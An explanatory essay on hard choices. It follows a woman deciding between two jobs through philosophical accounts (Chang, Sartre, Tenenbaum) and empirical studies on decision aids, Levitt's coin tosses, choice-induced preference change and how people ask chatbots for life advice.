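The sequence is plainly bad only because Nadia got almost nothing from her month away. If she had run the laboratory for a year and made a discovery there, her time away would have had value of its own, and coming home to £50,000 might be no worse than never having left.

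One answer, which the encyclopedia credits to Nien-hê Hsieh, is that choosing a career can change how its merits apply to you. To succeed in it, you may have to take a favourable attitude towards those merits. Once Nadia cares about her laboratory, the attractions of the local post may no longer count for her as they did, and the laboratory may have become the better option. Whether people's preferences do shift like this is partly a question for psychologists. The shift may take longer than a month, and it might never happen to someone who drifted into the job.

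Broome agrees that choosing sometimes creates value but doubts that it always does. His own answer applies from the first day. When Nadia chose the laboratory over her old post at £52,000, she also chose it over any worse local post, so she has already decided against the one at £50,000. As with the £61,000 offer, she may still change her mind if she repudiates that decision. Broome held this view in 2000, before he reached his stricter verdict based on vagueness. Before she returns, Nadia can usefully ask whether she now rejects her decision to move or is only tempted by the latest offer.

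Chrisoula Andreou, as Chang reports in a note, suggests that forming an intention can change what it is rational for a person to regard as her choice. On this view, once Nadia intends to build up the laboratory, she may reasonably think about whom to hire and what to study, and no longer treat "move or stay" as an open question. She would not need to make a decision about the advertisement for the local post. Like Bratman's policies, her intention would keep her from repeatedly reconsidering the move, but it would not give her a new reason to prefer the laboratory. Andreou's suggestion would need some account of when Nadia should reopen the question, for example if her mother became seriously ill.

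On Chang's account, the answer depends on how Nadia came to move. If she committed to running the laboratory, she may have most reason to stay there when the £50,000 post comes up. If she drifted, her given reasons still permit either job, so she may go back. According to the encyclopedia, will-based reasons "ensure" that people stick to their choice when they face the same decision again. That is too strong, because Chang insists that a commitment doesn't bind the future. If Nadia has second thoughts after a month, she may well have stopped putting her will behind the laboratory, and she would then no longer have a will-based reason to stay. Chang doesn't require her to stay anyway, as a resolute chooser would.

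By the time Nadia considers returning, the £52,000 post is no longer on offer. She can't recover the £2,000 by staying at the laboratory, so losing it is not a reason to stay. She can do more to avoid the loss before she resigns. She already knows then that she might change her mind and that the institute might fill her post, which is a given reason to protect herself. She could start by asking for a year's unpaid leave.

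## Sartre's student and the hospital patient: advice that leaves the choice open

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) describes a student of his who asked him what to do during the German occupation of France. The student's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him by going to England to join the Free French Forces. But his father had quarrelled with his mother and was inclined to collaborate with the Germans, so she lived alone with the student, her only consolation. He expected that his leaving, and perhaps his death, would plunge her into despair.

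If he stayed, he would certainly help one person. If he left, he might help a whole nation, but he might also wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or spend the war filling in forms in an office.

Sartre argues that general principles could not settle the student's choice. Under Christian doctrine, people should love their neighbour and take the harder road, but this doesn't determine whether the student should put his mother or his fellow patriots first, or which road is harder. Under Kant's ethics, he should treat people as ends and never as means. But if he stays with his mother, he risks treating the people who fight on his behalf as means, and if he joins them, he risks treating her as a means.

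The student therefore decided to trust his feelings. He would stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her, and otherwise he would go. Sartre objects that the student could measure this love only by what he did. He could truthfully say that he loved her enough to stay only if he had stayed, so using that love to justify staying would be what Sartre calls a vicious circle.

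Sartre thought that asking for advice did not help either, because people who choose an adviser already know roughly what the adviser will recommend. Some French priests supported the resistance, some collaborated, and some were waiting to see who would win. By choosing one of them, the student would also have chosen the advice he received. Sartre thought the student knew what to expect from him as well, and his whole reply was "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

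### What Sartre's answer leaves out

Sartre was right that the principles he considered do not settle his student's choice. The maxims Nadia might consult, such as "look after your parents" and "don't waste your talents", do not settle hers either. But a principle can be too general to decide a case even when one option is better. In the easy version of Nadia's choice, where the distant job offers only a grander title, she should stay even though the two maxims still conflict.

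The student also had more to go on than Sartre's reply suggests. He could have asked people who knew the route how many volunteers reached England, and he could have looked for a way to fight the occupation without leaving his mother. His feelings were better evidence than Sartre allows. What he had already given up for his mother in their years together would show something about how much he loved her, whatever he chose now. This avoids the circle, though it wouldn't tell him how much love is enough to outweigh his other reasons.

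In *Hard Choices*, Chang takes Sartre to deny that any reasons or values exist before the student chooses, which would put the student's choice outside rational agency altogether. Her own view keeps given reasons, which exist before the choice. Charles Taylor objects to Sartre's position in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977). He argues that the student faces a dilemma only because his mother and his country both have a claim on him that he did not create. If he had created those claims by choosing, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void.

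Sartre denies that his view makes choice capricious. The student cannot avoid choosing, since putting off the decision would mean staying, and he is responsible for what he does. Sartre compares him to a painter. Nobody can say in advance what a painter ought to paint, but that doesn't make the finished picture arbitrary. The comparison is helpful, although painters usually know much of what is wrong with a sketch before they know how to finish it.

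Sartre also holds that whoever chooses for himself chooses for everyone, because "nothing can be better for us unless it is better for all". This is hard to accept if, as Rabinowicz allows, people in Nadia's position may reasonably prefer either job.

Sartre's doubts about feelings raise a wider problem for anyone who thinks reasons depend on desires. Wang (2024), in *An internalist approach to hard choices*, points out that on such a view, a person facing a hard choice desires neither option more, but does not desire them equally. If settling the choice by deliberation means gaining more reason for one option, she has to come to desire that option more. Sartre does not explain how thinking could change her desires in this way, but several other philosophers offer accounts.

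### From "family" to "being there when her mother needs care"

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what promotes their ends, not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai rejected this in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), gave the example of someone who wants an interesting life or a good holiday. She usually has to work out what would count as one for her, in a form she could bring about, before she can look for the means. Henry Richardson later called this process specification. A person replaces a vague end with a more definite one by adding details such as when, where, how and for whom. Achieving the definite end must still count as achieving the vague one.

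Nadia could try this with "family". She asks herself what she would lose by moving. Seeing her mother on fewer weekends wouldn't trouble her much, since her mother has friends and is often out on Saturdays, but she could not forgive herself for being absent when her mother was ill. So where her mother is concerned, she specifies "family" as "being there when her mother needs care".

This makes different facts relevant. Nadia's mother will have a hip operation in the spring and will need someone in the house for six weeks afterwards. Nadia calls the laboratory and learns that she could work from her mother's home for that long. Moving now serves this end almost as well as staying. If her daughter is willing to change schools, the case for moving looks considerably stronger.

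But "being there" is still vague, and one further detail can change how the two jobs compare. If it means living with her mother during a planned convalescence, Nadia can do that from either job. If it means reaching her within an hour of a fall, she can't do that from 400 km away, and staying looks much better.

Whether she has discovered a ranking or made one seems to depend on the step. The step from weekends to care looks like a discovery, because she could have been wrong about it. If she cancelled a conference last winter when her mother had pneumonia, but has missed many Sunday lunches without much regret, her conduct supports the new description. The step from "care" to "within an hour" may create a ranking, if nothing she has done, felt or promised determines how quickly she must be able to arrive. In that case she is making her end more definite, and the ranking did not exist until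 she did so.

Someone who makes a ranking can easily make it favour the option she already wants. If Nadia decides that six weeks of care is what matters only after hearing that the laboratory will allow six weeks, she has probably chosen the job first and adjusted the end to fit. She can check by asking whether she would keep the specification if it favoured the other job. Richardson's own standard is coherence, which requires a specification to fit the rest of what a person cares about and can defend on reflection. This excludes some specifications, but Nadia may be able to construct two coherent ones, each favouring a different job. She would then face a hard choice between specifications instead of jobs.

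In his contribution to Chang's 1997 collection, Elijah Millgram argues that the ability to compare one's ends results from successful deliberation and isn't needed to begin it. He thinks people learn what matters to them, and how much, largely through experience. Nadia could spend two weeks at the laboratory before deciding and notice what it is like to hear about her mother's bad days by telephone. That may teach her more about "being there" than spending another evening with a list.

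Sartre could call all of this invention, but the student could have done it well or badly. He might have asked what avenging his brother required, and whether a desk job in Algiers would count. If it would not, the risk of ending up at a desk weighed heavily against leaving, and he had a reason to find out how great it was.

### Mary's retirement

Specification also bears on a puzzle about why people deliberate in such cases. Elson observes that house hunters often narrow their options to a small place near work, a bigger one further away and one that needs repairs, judge that none is better than the others, and still agonise over the choice. If they may take any of the three, it is unclear what they are trying to find out.

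Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, first distinguishes several ways a decision can be hard. Agreeing to lose an arm in order to survive is emotionally hard but needs little thought. Pulling off a stuck plaster takes willpower. Deciding whether to file taxes jointly with a spouse may take a lot of thought but cause no distress. A doctor might have one dose of a drug and two patients, only one of whom it would save. If she can't tell which one, she faces a dreadful choice, but she has nothing to work out and should just pick one.

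Chrisoula Andreou has argued, and Tenenbaum agrees, that regret can arise even when the options are commensurable. Someone who must leave a dying grandmother behind to save his children knows what to do and is still devastated. Tenenbaum therefore looks for the special difficulty of incommensurable choices in the deliberation rather than the feelings.

His main example is Mary, an academic who has advised many colleagues about early retirement. She has helped them with the finances and suggested projects, and has always concluded that retiring and carrying on were on a par. Now she has to decide for herself, and since nothing about her situation seems unusual, she is practically certain that her own options are on a par too. If that were all she needed to know, she could pick one without further thought, but that would be a bizarre way to decide about the rest of her life. It would be just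 as odd for a colleague to retire because Mary had told him, before hearing any details, that these options always turn out to be on a par.

Mary goes on thinking about her grandchild, her students and her savings, just as she would if she had no idea how the options compared. Ordinary uncertainty does not explain this very well. An investor who is already fairly sure that bonds are a better purchase than bitcoin, and keeps thinking, will tend to check her arithmetic and her sources instead.

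Tenenbaum argues that the existing accounts also fail to explain why Mary would be wrong to skip further thought. If her options are roughly equal, thinking more will not help her much. If "better" is vague, it is hard to see why deliberation should favour one way of making it precise. Elson's point about the benefits of further thought explains why she may keep thinking, but not why she would be wrong to stop.

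Chang's account at least leaves Mary something to do, which is to commit. Tenenbaum replies that this can't be how people actually deliberate. On Chang's own account, given reasons can't determine what Mary should commit to, yet she keeps weighing them. Chang could answer that Mary finds out which features she can put herself behind by thinking through the details of each life. That would explain why she keeps thinking about her grandchild, but it would mean that she weighs reasons to prepare for committing, not to decide what to commit to.

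### Choosing for a reason that holds up

Tenenbaum's own solution draws on Kant, who held that a shopkeeper deserves no moral credit for charging honest prices if he does so only because it is good for business. Tenenbaum extends this idea to rational choice in general, arguing that choosing well means choosing the right option for the reasons that make it right. On this view, whether Mary may retire depends on her reasons for retiring.

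He illustrates this with a menu. Asparagus soup is tasty and healthy, raw broccoli is healthier but not tasty, and cheese soufflé is tastier but not healthy. A diner may order the soup because she wants something both tasty and healthy. She may not order it purely for taste, because the soufflé is tastier, or purely for health, because the broccoli is healthier. So whether the soup is a permissible choice depends on why she wants it.

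The idea also explains a puzzle of Caspar Hare's. Suppose a man can save either his grandmother's portrait or his son's yearbook from a fire, and neither is better to save. If he knows the portrait has a $100 bill attached, he may still save the yearbook, because he wants the yearbook. But if the two are in closed boxes, he can't tell which is in which, and one box has $100 attached, it would be foolish to take the other. Any reason he could give for taking it, such as a 50% chance of saving the yearbook, applies equally to the box with the money.

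Mary knows that there is some good way of choosing to retire, but she doesn't yet know whether hers is one. Suppose she retires to live near her family in Minnesota. She could have done her present job from there, but she deleted the email about it without reading it. She could have lived near her family and kept her salary, so her reason for retiring does not hold up. If she had retired to write a novel, that reason might have held up, since even a flexible job would leave her too little time. Her ends are always partly indefinite, so each time she makes one more specific, she may find that the other option would serve it better. She can't check every possibility and has to stop at some point, but it would be careless not to check at all.

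This suggests that Nadia could usefully ask what she wants from the move and whether she could get it by staying. If she wants more time for research, her present institute might agree to reduce her teaching. If she wants to lead her own laboratory, the institute probably can't offer her that. She might take the new job in either case, but only in the second would her reason clearly be a reason to move rather than stay.

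Tenenbaum concedes that he has no conclusive argument for the Kantian idea. He supports it with the case of Jeri, who lets a planner decide where to live, whom to marry and when to divorce. The planner reasons much better than Jeri and always chooses well, but rarely explains why. Something seems badly wrong with Jeri's life, and Tenenbaum doubts that even better choices by the planner could make up for it. Someone who thinks that understanding one's own choices is just one good among others will not be convinced, because on that view a good enough planner could make up for the lack of it.

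A sceptic can also say, more simply, that Mary overlooked the option of working from Minnesota and so was wrong to be certain that her options were on a par. Tenenbaum replies that if every way of retiring counts as a separate option, the list soon becomes too long for anyone to use. That is true, but it may be a reason to think that people are seldom entitled to Mary's certainty, which would leave a larger role for ordinary uncertainty than he allows. Tenenbaum and the sceptic would give Nadia much the same advice, which is to examine particular plans before she concludes that she may take either job.

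His account does not always require deliberation. The man at the fire can grab the portrait or the yearbook without further thought, because his reason for saving each is clear and more detail is unlikely to change it. Costella (2024), in *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends*, also allows some arbitrary choice, holding that a person facing a hard choice may "pick" but may not "plump".

### Decision aids for patients

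Doctors routinely meet choices of this kind. Many women with early breast cancer can have either the whole breast removed or only the tumour, followed by radiotherapy. Survival is similar, so the choice depends largely on how a woman feels about losing the breast, going through radiotherapy and living with some risk that the cancer will return in the breast. A post from the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities applies Chang's view to medicine. It recommends considering how each option expresses values such as relieving suffering, supporting life and respecting parents' rights over their child's treatment, and then committing to care about some of them more than others. If Chang is right that nobody can create reasons for anyone else, a doctor can help a patient consider the options but can't make the commitment for them.

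Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos and websites designed to help with the first part. They set out the options, give the probabilities of benefits and harms, and encourage patients to think about what matters to them. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Dawn Stacey and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 studies with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions. The table gives its main comparisons with usual care.

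| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about one's values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
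| Regret, out of 100 | No clear difference | 22 |

Stacey and colleagues rated the evidence on the first outcome as moderately certain and the rest as highly certain. Consultations lasted about a minute and a half longer when patients used an aid during them. These are good results for so little extra time, and the gains in knowledge are especially well supported. An adviser can evidently help people a great deal without telling them what to choose.

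The first outcome, whether a choice matches the patient's values, needs more care. Researchers have to measure her values separately, for instance by asking whether she has a favourable attitude to a screening test and then checking whether she takes it. This works if her values favour one option. But if her options are incommensurable, her values favour neither, and a measure that classes her as "for" or "against" the test will count one of two reasonable choices as a mismatch.

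The two results on feeling uninformed and unclear come from the Decisional Conflict Scale, a questionnaire on which patients rate how informed, clear, supported and certain they feel. A lower score shows that a patient feels better prepared, but not that one treatment is better or that she has found it. Her score might fall because she learned the risks, worked out what she cared about, or was told what to do by a confident relative. It might also rise for a good reason, such as learning that a treatment she had taken for granted has a serious drawback. The regret results support this distinction, since patients who used decision aids felt clearer beforehand but did not regret their choices noticeably less.

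Some aids go further and ask patients to rate or rank what matters to them. In *Clarifying Values* (2021), Holly Witteman and colleagues reviewed 33 articles on trials of 43 such methods. The methods reduced the share of people whose choices conflicted with their stated values by about four percentage points. They also reduced decisional conflict by a fifth of a standard deviation, usually considered a small effect.

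Multicriteria decision analysis did better than the other methods at matching choices to values. In this method, the patient rates how much each consideration matters, and a calculation combines her ratings into a score for each option. Its success is not very surprising, since showing people which option their ratings favour will bring their choices closer to those ratings. The method has the same limitation as the scorecard that put a value on Nadia's weekends, because it ranks options even when they are incommensurable.

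### When the doctor recommends a treatment

Patients often ask their doctor what to do, and many doctors tell them. Rosmarie Mendel and colleagues (2012) tested how such advice affects patients' choices in *Do physicians' recommendations pull patients away from their preferred treatment options?* They gave 102 inpatients with schizophrenia and 101 outpatients with multiple sclerosis a hypothetical treatment choice. After each patient stated a preference, a doctor recommended the other option. Of the patients with schizophrenia, 48% switched to that option, as did 26% of those with multiple sclerosis. Patients who followed the advice were less satisfied with their decision than those who didn't.

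The choice was imaginary, and patients might hold to their preferences more firmly when their own health is at stake, or less firmly when they are frightened. Switching can also be reasonable, because a doctor usually knows things the patient does not, and a patient who changes her mind on learning them may end up closer to what she values. But the lower satisfaction suggests that many of these patients gave way without being persuaded.

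Sartre's remark about choosing a priest has a counterpart in medicine. *Comparison of Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists for Treatment of Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* (Floyd Fowler and colleagues, 2000) reports a survey of American radiation oncologists and urologists, who perform the surgery. For the men they were asked about, 93% of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought surgery and radiotherapy equally effective. Sartre's student supposedly knew what his adviser would say, but a man who has just learned that he has cancer may not realise that he has partly chosen his treatment by choosing which specialist to see.

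A doctor can reduce this influence without refusing to answer. She can ask what the patient cares about before giving an opinion, and then say which of those concerns her recommendation depends on. If she recommends surgery because the patient wants the tumour out, but he cares more about avoiding incontinence, he can see that her recommendation isn't based on what matters most to him.

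## Tossing a coin over quitting a job: what follows when people settle a choice

In *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt tested the effects of random advice. He set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Two and six months later, he asked them what they had done and how happy they were.

The site opened in January 2013, and Levitt promoted it mainly through the podcast and blog of *Freakonomics*, the popular economics book he co-wrote. About 165,000 people visited over the following year and made 22,511 usable tosses. Among the major questions, "Should I quit my job?" drew the most tosses (2,186), followed by whether to break up with a partner (1,686). Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. Before tossing, people rated their happiness and estimated how likely they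 were to make the change. About 30% also named a friend or relative whom Levitt could survey.

If the coin had no influence, about half of people's actions would match it by chance. After two months, 63% of respondents had followed the toss. For the decisions Levitt classed as important, the figure was 56%, and people were 11 percentage points more likely to make a change after heads than after tails. The coin therefore seems to have decided the choice for about one person in nine. Levitt suggests that many of them were so undecided that a wish to please him was enough to make them follow the coin, or that leaving the decision to a coin spared them regret.

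### Happier after a change

Six months later, people who had made an important change were about one point happier, on a ten-point scale, than people who had not. People who quit their jobs may differ from those who stay in other ways, so this gap alone doesn't show that the change made them happier. But the coin divided people at random, so Levitt could compare the heads and tails groups. He divided the difference in their average happiness by the difference in the share who had made a change. If the coin affected happiness only through what people did, the result is the average effect of making a change on people whose choice depended on the coin.

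For important decisions, the heads group was about a quarter of a point happier at six months. Since the coin had swayed only about 11% of people, this implies a gain of 2.2 points per person swayed. At two months the estimated gain was about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. The table gives the six-month results, with approximate 95% ranges based on Levitt's standard errors.

| Decision | Extra share who changed after heads | Estimated effect of changing on happiness | Approximate range |
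|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11 points | +2.2 | +0.9 to +3.4 |
| Quit a job | 7 points | +5.2 | +0.7 to +9.7 |
| Break up | 16 points | +2.7 | +0.2 to +5.2 |
| Move | 9 points | +3.2 | −2.3 to +8.6 |
| All less important decisions | 30 points | −0.1 | −0.5 to +0.3 |

The estimate for quitting a job is too imprecise to rely on, since its range covers almost the whole scale. It is also very sensitive to any other effect the coin may have had. If getting heads cheered people up by a tenth of a point, whether or not they quit, dividing by 7% would turn this into an apparent gain of 1.4 points from quitting.

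Many people did not answer the later surveys, so Levitt used the friends' reports to check for bias. According to the friends, people who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply. Levitt calculates that this accounts for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at two months, and for 25–30% at six months. For important decisions, he found no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply after heads and unhappy people after tails, which would have been a more serious problem for the happiness estimate. People who had made a change also did not seem to exaggerate how happy they were, since their friends described much the same difference. But too few friends replied to give a useful estimate of the effect of the change itself.

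### What an average gain leaves open

Thousands of people who could not decide took part in Levitt's study, and those who made a change ended up happier on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. This looks like a problem for Raz and Chang, because an epistemicist could say that one option had been better all along and the participants had failed to see it.

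But an average gain doesn't show that any particular person's options were ranked. Suppose the coin leads ten people to quit their jobs, and six gain five points of happiness while four lose two. The average gain is 2.2 points, as in Levitt's results, yet four people would have been happier staying. Levitt could not observe the same person both quitting and staying, so he could not tell who gained. Nadia also can't tell whether she would gain or lose.

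Even if all ten had gained, happiness would be only one of the things at stake. Raz and Chang can accept that one job would make Nadia happier without being better overall. Levitt's result would count against them directly only if the covering consideration were the person's own happiness six months later. Nadia also wants to know what she owes her mother and daughter. Levitt asked people how happy they were after breaking up but did not ask the partners they had left.

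Many of his participants were probably not facing hard choices in Chang's sense. The decisions he counts as important include whether to quit smoking, and someone who tosses a coin over that may already know which option is better and want a push to act. About 8% of all participants said beforehand that there was no chance they would make the change. The participants were also mostly young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to consult a coin about a personal decision.

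The experiment still gives Nadia some reason to question her forecasts. If she is leaning towards staying because she expects to be miserable in a new city, she may be overestimating the danger, as Levitt thinks many people do. But the effect of moving house was unclear, and she would be leaving for a particular job 400 km away, not simply quitting. An assistant that told her "people who make a change are happier" would be presenting a very uncertain average as a prediction about her.

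The results also don't show that people gain a reason for an option by choosing it. Levitt asked people whether they were happy and whether they had decided correctly, but not whether they had put their will behind an option. Someone can drift into a new job because of a coin toss and be happy there, so her happiness doesn't show that she had a will-based reason to take it.

### Noticing a leaning

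People also toss coins without meaning to obey them. Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder (2019), in *Catalyzing decisions*, describe a law graduate choosing between a prestigious firm with high pay and long hours and a smaller company with lower pay and more flexible hours. He made lists and talked to other people but still could not decide, so he tossed a coin. It came up for the prestigious firm, but he disliked the result and took the job at the smaller company.

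To test whether a random suggestion strengthens people's feelings, Jaffé and colleagues had 78 people choose an imaginary five-course meal from pairs of dishes, with a coin toss before each choice. Half of the participants treated the result as a suggestion, and the other half were told to ignore it. Participants rated how strongly they had felt which dish they preferred just after the toss. On a seven-point scale, the first group averaged 3.9 and the second 2.1. People told to ignore the coin may have been reluctant to admit a reaction, so a second study used a die that gave a suggestion on some rolls and none on others. The difference was smaller, 2.7 with a suggestion against 2.0 without one, and even after a suggestion, people most often described their reaction as indifference. Participants did not simply follow the suggestions in either study.

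A strong feeling about a toss could still mislead. Jaffé and Greifeneder (2021), in *This outcome feels right!*, asked people to rate 50 art posters and, at least a week later, to choose between pairs they had rated almost equally. Some saw a coin toss first and said how right its suggestion felt. In the largest of the three studies, with 114 people, the suggestion felt 1.6 points more right on a seven-point scale when it matched the poster they had rated slightly higher. About 73% chose the poster they had rated higher, but seeing a toss did not make this more likely.

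If Nadia is disappointed when the coin comes up for staying, she may have noticed a leaning towards the laboratory. But each pair of posters included one that the person had already rated higher, and Nadia may have no such leaning. She can test this by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. If that would disappoint her too, she is probably reacting to what she would give up with either job. If only staying disappoints her, her reaction may point to something her comparison left out, such as how tired she is of her present work, though she should avoid counting the laboratory's appeal twice.

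Nadia should also make her telephone calls before she tosses the coin. According to a summary on the University of Basel's website, people who see a coin toss ask for less further information than people who do not, and mostly keep to their provisional decision. That saves time if they already know enough, but if Nadia hasn't yet asked whether the laboratory renews its contracts, she could miss something important. An advantage of the coin is that its result, unlike the advice of most advisers, can't be influenced by what she hopes to hear. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the benefit of consulting oracles of any kind lies in formulating the question and examining one's own reaction, not in the answer.

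### Coming to prefer what one chose

Hsieh suggested that choosing a career can change how its merits apply to a person. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this idea since 1956, when Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. People typically rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance. Dwelling on the merits of something you have turned down is uncomfortable, so you come to think less of it.

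Half a century later, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this design can produce such a shift even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman consistently likes one print at 7 out of 10 and another at 5, but rates both at 6 the first time because she is in a hurry. She then chooses the first print because she likes it more. When she rates them again, more carefully, she gives them 7 and 5, a two-point gap that the choice did not cause.

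Errors like hers do not cancel out over many people, because researchers sort the ratings by what each person chose, and that choice reflects preferences the first rating missed. Some experiments made the problem worse by excluding people who chose the item they had rated lower, typically about a quarter of participants, while keeping everyone in a comparison group that made no choice. Chen and Risen showed that the ratings moved apart even when people gave both sets before choosing. They also offered a mathematical proof of their objection. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* gives a counterexample to their theorem as they stated it, but also describes the original design as flawed.

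One remedy is to compare a group that rates, chooses and rates again, as in Brehm's design, with a group that rates twice and then chooses. Both groups will show the false shift, but only the first can show an effect of choosing, so any extra shift in the first group is evidence of a real change. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected for the problem, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that selective publication explained it. Chen and Risen were right about the flaw, but people do seem to come to prefer what they have chosen, at least a little.

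The reason is less certain. Another classic test of dissonance asks people to argue against their own beliefs and then measures whether they have changed their minds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a repeat of that test in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 participants, which cast doubt on the test as evidence for dissonance. This weakens the usual explanation of the results on choice, but not the results themselves, which come from a different design.

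The shift may be larger in choices like Nadia's. According to *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (2026), it is especially large when options are close in value, when people are unsure how much they value them, and when the options have very different merits. But those conditions also make ratings less reliable, which enlarges the false shift. Choosing between prints is also very different from choosing between careers. According to *Does choice change preferences?*, how to study choices with trade-offs in economically important settings is still an unresolved problem.

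Suppose Nadia would come to prefer whichever job she took. This might comfort her, since she would be less likely to spend years regretting her decision. But it doesn't help her choose, because it would happen whether she quit or stayed.

It would not show that she had gained a reason for her choice either. Suppose the laboratory offers her the same post at £60,000 or £61,000, and she carelessly signs the contract for £60,000. If she grows fond of that contract, she has come to prefer what she chose, but she still had more reason to sign the other one. A change in preference can bring new reasons. If she comes to enjoy running the laboratory, her life there goes better, which is a good reason to stay. But that is a given reason, which she could acquire even if she had drifted into the job. A will-based reason would not depend on her coming to like the laboratory any better, so experiments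 that measure liking can't show whether such reasons exist.

### Leaving a way back

A year's unpaid leave would let Nadia return to her old post, but some evidence suggests that being able to reverse a choice makes people less satisfied with it. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert asked photography students to choose which of their prints to keep. Only some could change their minds later. The students expected this to make no difference to how much they liked their prints, but those who could change their minds liked them less. Most people still wanted to be able to change their minds.

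Nadia has better reason than the students to want the option to change her mind. A student who keeps the wrong print loses very little, whereas Nadia could lose a permanent post near a mother who may need her. The leave is probably worth some loss of satisfaction. She might reduce that loss by setting a date, perhaps nine months into the job, to decide whether to return, so that she doesn't reopen the question every week.

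If she instead made it impossible to go back, she might well be more content at the laboratory. But if people like a print more just because they can't exchange it, her contentment would be poor evidence that moving had been the better choice.

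## "Should I quit my job?": how people put such questions to chatbots

Visitors to Levitt's website tossed a coin to help decide whether to quit their jobs. Many people now ask a chatbot such questions, and it can ask about the job before answering.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In about 38,000 of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Careers accounted for 26% of these requests, just behind health at 27%.

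Faisal (2026) reports a higher figure for ChatGPT in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. An OpenAI employee gave The New York Times an internal document that put life advice at about 15% of conversations, nearly half of it about relationships and other interpersonal problems. The two companies may have counted different kinds of requests, since Anthropic left out those for facts or general opinions. Outsiders can't check either figure. The AI researcher Anka Reuel says of such company data in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate it."

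### Asking for a decision or for options

Cheng and colleagues say that people use a chatbot as an "oracle" when they ask it to judge or decide a personal matter for them, instead of asking for help in reaching their own judgement or decision. They began with nine roles that other researchers had identified in relationship advice, read batches of real messages, and settled on four tasks, each with an oracle role and an alternative. The questions in the table are ones Nadia might ask.

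| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I keep putting off my reply?" | Contextualizer: "What are some common reasons for putting off a reply like this?" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Would it be selfish to move away from my mother?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see a move like this?" |
| Choosing | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "How could I try the job without giving up my post?" |
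| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write my answer to the laboratory." | Editor: "Make my letter to the laboratory shorter." |

A decision-maker picks or approves one course of action. A strategist sets out approaches and their consequences and leaves the person to choose. An evaluator judges whether something is right, fair or likely. A deliberator explains what bears on that judgement without making it.

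Nadia treats the assistant as a decision-maker when she asks "So which?", but her question isn't foolish. In the easy version of her choice, an assistant that only listed her options would be withholding something useful. The typology classifies what people ask for. It doesn't cover whether their questions have answers, and Cheng and colleagues don't say which questions people should decide themselves.

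### How often people ask for a decision

Cheng and colleagues applied the typology to two public collections of messages. They used 60,376 messages with some personal element from WildChat, sent to ChatGPT models between February 2023 and May 2024. They used another 8,526 from ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026 from 1,058 people's conversations with various models. In total, 18% of the WildChat messages and 38% of the ThoughtTrace messages fitted any of the eight roles. The rest did not fit because they concerned other things, such as facts, code or fiction.

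People asked the chatbot to act as an oracle more than 90% of the time when they wanted to understand or judge something, but only about 45% of the time when they were choosing what to do. They asked for options slightly more often than for a decision, and they hardly ever asked what might make their conduct fair or unfair.

The researchers also recruited 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. They donated labels for 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026, but not the messages themselves. Among their personal questions, the share of oracle requests rose fairly steadily from quarter to quarter (a correlation with time of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfectly straight rise). The share of requests for a decision grew, while the share of requests for strategy shrank. In messages about work and learning, the odds of a request for a decision grew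 by about 35% a year between September 2024 and August 2026. They did not grow in messages about relationships.

The evidence for a general rise is weaker than the correlation suggests. Oracle requests went from 7.3% to 13.0% of all donated messages, but this trend was not statistically significant, and the first period contained only 82 messages from three people. In WildChat, most of the trends also lost significance when the researchers counted every message. People may be asking differently because chatbots have changed, or the people using them may have changed.

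The donors often misjudged their own habits, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role they used most. They ranked asking for a decision fourth among the eight roles, but it was the most common in their data. They ranked asking for considerations second, but it was second to last.

After seeing the results, 23 donors said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 said they intended to rely on it less as an oracle. One wrote that they tended to let AI decide "when I'm under stress, or facing big decisions in my life". The wording of the results may have encouraged such regrets, because the label for one kind of request, "Tell me what to think or do", is less flattering than the label for the other, "Help me work it out myself".

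### What an automatic label can establish

Cheng and colleagues had too many messages to read by hand, so they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label them. They checked its labels against those of two human experts on 219 messages. The model agreed with each expert on more than 70% of messages, compared with 11% expected from guessing, and about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This is enough agreement to establish a large difference, such as the one between questions about judging and questions about choosing, but the labels are less reliable evidence of a change of a few percentage points.

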